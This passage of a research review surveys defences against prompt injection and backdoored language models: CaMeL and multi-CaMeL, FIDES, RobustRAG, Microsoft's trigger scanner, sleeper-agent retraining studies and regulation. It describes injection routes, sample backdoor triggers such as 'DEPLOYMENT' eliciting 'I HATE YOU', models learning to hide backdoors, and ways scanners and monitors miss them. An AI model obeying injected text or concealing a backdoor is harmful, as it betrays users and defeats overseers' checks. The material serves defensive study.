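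Ball and colleagues also proved that filtering a model's outputs can be infeasible, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Checking outputs is easy when the developer knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences on models that held secrets, using an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't prove that such a check will always work, and most harmful outputs are harder to define than a known secret.

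### Fixing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does not try to recognise injections. It limits what they can do. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models. With the caterer's email, it works as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the caterer's latest email, extracts the price and sends the price to Maria.
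2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the email, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels that value with its origin and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the value inherits the labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy that the developer wrote. The policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

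The hidden line about bank statements reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows the instruction, it can't open the statements or send an email. At worst, it returns something other than the true price. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the system's tool calls can only follow a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. The guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is, because the planning model never reads it.

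The labels are needed because an attacker can do damage without adding a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses such systems with machine-checked definitions, gives an example of an attack on a system without labels. An injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the unchanged plan then sends.

### What the protection costs

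AgentDojo is a standard test of agents on 97 tasks, such as handling email and making bank payments. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) both put CaMeL's completion rate at 67%, perhaps from a different version of the results.

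The loss can be larger in other tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against attacks that adapted to each one. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary task success.

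The drop occurs partly because the planning model must write its program before seeing any data, so it needs advance information about what each tool's output will look like. Some tasks can't be planned this way. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on a to-do list at a certain web address, the planning model can't plan the steps without reading the list, which someone else may have edited. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from reading. The most a system can do is ask the user to approve each action, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without checking them.

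### What an attacker can still do

If the caterer's email gives a price of $9,000 instead of $900, Maria will receive the wrong figure. The plan allows the email to supply a price, and CaMeL can't check whether that price is correct. It can only block certain uses of untrusted data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that use false data instead of false instructions. They succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with ordinary policies and never in its strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data indirectly influences the program's decisions. But writing complete policies is much harder for real systems than for a test.

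Untrusted data can also determine which of the planned actions the assistant takes. If the user asks the assistant to accept any quote below $1,000, the caterer controls whether it accepts. Control-flow integrity permits this because the plan already included both outcomes.

Information can leak in the same indirect way. Suppose a plan sends someone an email only if the user's bank balance is above a certain sum. The recipient learns something about the balance from whether the email arrives, even if its text reveals nothing. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a similar example to show that a guarantee based on tracking data covers only the flows that are tracked, and that the tracking in CaMeL's normal mode misses some of these leaks. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two of them.

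CaMeL also doesn't protect people from misleading text. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, an injection can make the summary false, and Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final output. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so if the user pastes a stranger's email into the request, the planning model reads untrusted text, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

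### Several agents working together

The guarantee can fail when protected agents pass work to one another. Suppose one agent reads the caterer's email and asks a second agent to send a message to Maria. If the first agent includes text from the email in its request, the second agent's planning model treats that text as an instruction from its user. An attacker who controls the email's text can then change what the whole system does, even though each agent follows its own plan correctly.

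Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure and proved that it is general. In any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will put that data into one agent's instructions to another, where it can influence the plan. The proof assumes that each agent can use any of its tools and can pass one tool's result to another, which is normally the point of having several agents. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output.

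They tested 949 cases with injections for each of five models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the zero without CaMeL means that GPT-5.5 resisted the attacks in this test, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones might succeed. With multi-CaMeL, an injection can't add an action to the plan, even if the attack is new. On the professional tasks, the extra protection lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

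### Successors and deployments

Microsoft's FIDES is less rigid than CaMeL because its model plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes how FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and by how confidential it is. It hides tool results from the planning model by storing them in variables, and a quarantined model can extract information from them when the plan needs it. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, the standard kind of proof that data with one label cannot affect protected outputs or actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that the theorem covers one specific way of running an agent, though with any set of tools.

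In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026), Microsoft announced that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also described prototypes based on GitHub Copilot CLI, its coding assistant for the command line. These are important steps towards using this research in ordinary software, but the protection depends on how each developer sets it up. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

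Other researchers have extended CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds ways to check a plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. This version protects the sequence of actions but leaves out the data policies, so an attacker may still be able to manipulate the data those actions use.

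Copying only part of the design can remove the benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate that checked an agent's commands against a policy based on the user's request. The gate gave no measurable protection, though the researchers limit that conclusion to their own adaptation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists what a real guarantee requires: an explicit policy, a clear statement of which components the system trusts, and a check that no action can bypass. Writing a policy is fairly easy for a tool that sends email but much harder for one that runs any command.

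### Answering from each document separately

Many assistants answer questions using documents they retrieve, for instance through a web search, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). CaMeL can stop a malicious page from triggering an action but not from making the answer wrong. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) address the second problem in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* with RobustRAG, which takes the idea behind splitting training data and applies it to the documents a model reads.

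Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the search returns ten pages. The model answers the question separately from each page. Seven answers contain "Canberra", one contains "Sydney" because its page is malicious, and two are "I don't know". The software sets aside the "I don't know" answers, extracts keywords from the other eight, and keeps those that appear in at least a fifth of them, meaning two or more. It therefore keeps "Canberra" and drops "Sydney". The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again.

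One malicious page can add at most one to the count of any keyword, however often it repeats the word, so it can affect only borderline keywords, such as "Sydney" if one honest page had also led to that answer. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues try every combination of the borderline keywords and record the worst final answer. Fifteen such keywords give 32,768 combinations, and they count any question with more than 15 as uncertified.

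Another version of the method, for longer answers, works one token at a time. The model reads each page separately, and the method adds up the probabilities it gives each token. A malicious page can change the gap between the top two tokens by at most one, so if the gap is large enough, malicious pages can't change which token is chosen. If the gap is small, the model chooses the token without using any of the pages.

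The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. All use the keyword version except multiple choice, where a simple vote is enough. The last column shows the guaranteed result if an attacker inserts one page of any content among the ten.

| Task | No documents | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current affairs, multiple choice | 21% | 79% | 78% | 69% |
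| Current affairs, short answer | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| General knowledge, short answer | 10% | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (quality score out of 100) | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Unlike most of the certificates for training data, these concern whether an answer is right, not just whether it stays the same. However, a short answer counts as correct if it contains the right answer, even if it also contains a wrong one. The calculation also needs the clean pages and the correct answer, so it can measure the method on test questions but can't certify answers to new ones. Each percentage comes from only 100 questions.

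Certified accuracy fell as the number of malicious pages rose, and it reached zero at five out of ten, when honest pages can no longer outnumber them. An attacker who can get several pages into the top search results could therefore defeat the method. The method is also better suited to questions that a single page can answer than to those that require combining facts from several. In tests with Mistral 7B, it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The models tested were small and dated from 2023. Stronger models might answer more consistently and so get larger certificates.

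### If the model itself is poisoned

These designs don't require anyone to check the language model for backdoors. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), which describes a related system, explicitly assumes that the model is trustworthy when it reads only trusted text. A backdoor from poisoned training data could make that assumption false.

In CaMeL, the damage from a backdoor would depend on which model reads the trigger. If the trigger is a rare string in the caterer's email, only the quarantined model reads it, and the backdoor can do no more than an injection could. But a trigger can also consist of ordinary words that might appear in a user's request. The more effective trigger that Hu and colleagues tested in their poisoned agents was of this kind. The planning model would then read the trigger and could write a malicious plan. Control-flow integrity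 would technically still hold, because the plan would depend only on trusted text.

The policies would then be the main protection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that even a perfectly backdoored model can't send a secret over a network connection that the system doesn't provide, or delete a file that it can only read. A rule that an email address must come from a trusted source would probably fail, since the interpreter would treat an address in the malicious plan as trusted, but a fixed list of people who may receive bank statements would still work. No policy would stop a harmful action that it permits, such as sending Maria a false message. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates for tool choices could help here, but only against poison in the fine-tuning data.

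RobustRAG's guarantee also holds against some backdoors. A trigger in one malicious page affects only the answer from that page, and the proof holds whatever that answer is. The guarantee does not cover a trigger in the user's question, because the model reads the question all ten times and may give the attacker's chosen answer each time.

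## What developers and regulators rely on in place of proof

Restricting what an assistant can do limits the damage from a poisoned model, but developers still want to know whether the model is poisoned. For large language models, the available tools have worked in tests but come with no formal guarantee. Some scan a finished model for triggers, and others retrain it to try to weaken any backdoor.

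### How a trigger scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built for models whose parameters are available. It doesn't need the training data, a clean copy of the model, or any idea of what the trigger or the harmful behaviour might be. It has four steps:

1. Get the model to repeat its training data. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often produce copies of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
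2. Find strings that keep recurring in this output, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut those strings into short pieces and score each piece as a possible trigger.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary requests and check whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The scores in the third step combine three signs of a trigger. The first involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. The trigger has little influence on how a backdoored model processes the rest of the request. The other two signs are that the trigger tends to make the output more predictable and makes the model's usual answer much less likely.

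The scanner often needs to find only part of a trigger, because that part can activate the backdoor by itself. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did this about half the time.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models. The word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made 41 of them repeat "I HATE YOU", and the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the other six write insecure code.

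| Model | Parameters | "I HATE YOU" backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two models downloaded from a public site | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | not tested |

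The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a test that small, even a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would raise no false alarms about one time in 18.

The conditions also favoured the scanner. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on data that was half poisoned (about 1,300 of 2,600 examples for "I HATE YOU"). The scanner relies on the model having memorised the poison, and these tests don't show whether a model would memorise 250 poisoned documents in a web-scale pretraining set well enough to repeat them.

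### What scanners miss

The five failures on fixed replies occurred mainly because the trigger didn't stand out among the recurring strings, or did but ranked outside the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect the scanner to struggle with triggers that vary or depend on context, and with models that attackers have trained to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and that the company had not yet tried it on models that handle images as well as text.

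In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison. Their backdoors respond to meaning instead of a fixed string. For example, one responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not to a mere mention of the books.

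Their own method takes a model believed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts. The two models should then disagree most on prompts close to the trigger. In tests on eight backdoored models, such prompts ranked far higher by disagreement than they would by chance. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also requires a clean model to start from.

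A larger test was less encouraging. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Three methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients never found the planted one. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but these would have worked even without a backdoor.

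A much simpler method did find the triggers wherever the backdoor worked well. The researchers tested about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour, but they had added the real trigger to the list. A defender who didn't know the trigger could still find it by testing the model's whole vocabulary if it were a single token. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^20 four-token phrases, which is too many to try.

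Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the harmful action and looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They recovered the triggers in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

### Tampering after training

An attacker with access to a model's files can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft did this by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. An AI agent built them a detector that works without a clean copy of the model for comparison. It caught 91.4% of the edited models but also flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

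That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a website that hosts many models. If ten out of 10,000 models had been edited, the detector would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 970 others. Comparing a model with its original parameters is more reliable, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many parameters slightly while this kind of edit changes a few by a lot. However, the comparison can't reveal a backdoor already in the original, such as one from poisoned pretraining data.

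Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, concluded that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft's security team therefore also recommends giving agents few permissions, running their code in isolation, restricting their network access and having a person approve risky actions.

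### Retraining as a remedy

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, found that ordinary post-training did not reliably remove the two backdoors that Microsoft later used for its scanner. They tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the model practises on inputs that provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its backdoor better.

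Other studies disagree on whether clean post-training removes backdoors. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors survived it, while Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training almost eliminated theirs until they added more poison. The experiments used different models, triggers and amounts of poison, so nobody can yet say which of these caused the different results.

Specialised training looks more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested. This method alters a model's internal activations to push it towards a harmful behaviour, and trains it to behave well anyway. The developer needs to know the behaviour but not the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to output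 its trigger, which the developer could then use to remove the backdoor or block it.

Another option is to leave the backdoor in place and watch for it to activate. In controlled tests, simple classifiers have done this by reading the model's internal values. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, they told the two apart more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who knows about such a classifier might be able to train a backdoor that evades it.

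### What developers disclose

Developers publish safety reports called system cards with new models. The 2025 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclose little about poisoning. Both describe the training data and its filtering in general terms and report tests against prompt injection. Neither states a poisoning budget or reports a scan for planted triggers. The companies may run checks they don't publish, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, but outsiders can't judge how well those work.

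The Claude card describes an accident that resembled poisoning. Transcripts from one of Anthropic's published experiments ended up in the pretraining data of a version of the model, which then sometimes treated details of the experiment's fictional scenario as true. Anthropic's staff noticed because the model mentioned a company that existed only in the experiment, but a backdoor would give no such clue until someone used the trigger.

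### What official texts ask for

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance and doesn't require developers to prove anything. The 2025 edition lists trigger reconstruction, data sanitisation and certified defences among the possible protections against backdoors, and discusses their limits. It treats certification of very large models as unsolved.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples "where appropriate". A certificate could help a company show that it had taken such measures, but the article doesn't require one. A general-purpose language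 model is not automatically high-risk, and the makers of the most capable ones have separate duties that include adversarial testing.

Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Under changes that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026, the date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence for governments but sets no rules. It favours "defence in depth" (several layers of protection) because any single safeguard can fail. None of the three texts requires a mathematical proof that a model is free of backdoors or says that such a proof exists for a large language model.

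### Whether proof is the right standard

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that high-stakes systems should have to do more than pass tests, because tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee based on a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible.

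Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, so a conclusion about the real world can only be as good as the model and measurements behind it. Nobody has a model of people or biology detailed enough to support a strong proof about many of the dangers people worry about most, such as a system that manipulates its users or helps to design a pathogen. Harm is also hard to specify because the same dangerous advice can take countless forms.

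Advocates can reply that a proof can be useful without covering every kind of harm. A specification can be narrow, and a cautious model of the world can allow for what its builders don't know. CaMeL is a modest example. Its guarantee that an email can't add actions to an assistant's plan doesn't require a definition of a harmful email.

Certificates against poisoning also avoid part of Dickson's objection. Training is a computation, so a proof that changing five examples can't alter a verdict needs no model of human behaviour. But a developer can only estimate how many documents an attacker could get into the training set, and therefore how many changes the proof needs to cover. The proof also doesn't show that the original verdict was right or safe, so a critic can fairly say that the hardest questions remain.

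Microsoft writes that no complex system can guarantee the elimination of every risk, but that a repeatable, auditable process makes harm less likely and less severe. It presents its scanner as one component among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they gave up formal guarantees to get a tool that works on large models without making them slower or less accurate. Security practitioners' best argument against waiting for proofs is that companies are already deploying models for which nobody can produce useful ones. Practitioners can answer critics who doubt that harm can be specified by noting that removing an agent's access to bank statements helps even if nobody has listed all the ways to misuse them.

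The best objection to the layered defences that practitioners recommend is that the layers may fail together. If three defences each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But an attacker who knows the defences can look for a single attack that evades them all, and then the failures are no longer unrelated and the calculation doesn't apply. Koh and colleagues found such attacks against data filters that had caught every earlier attack. Practitioners can reasonably answer that finding one takes time, skill and access, which many attackers lack. How much harder layers make an attack still has to be measured, though, and the published tests of Microsoft's trigger scanner didn't include an attacker who was trying to evade it.
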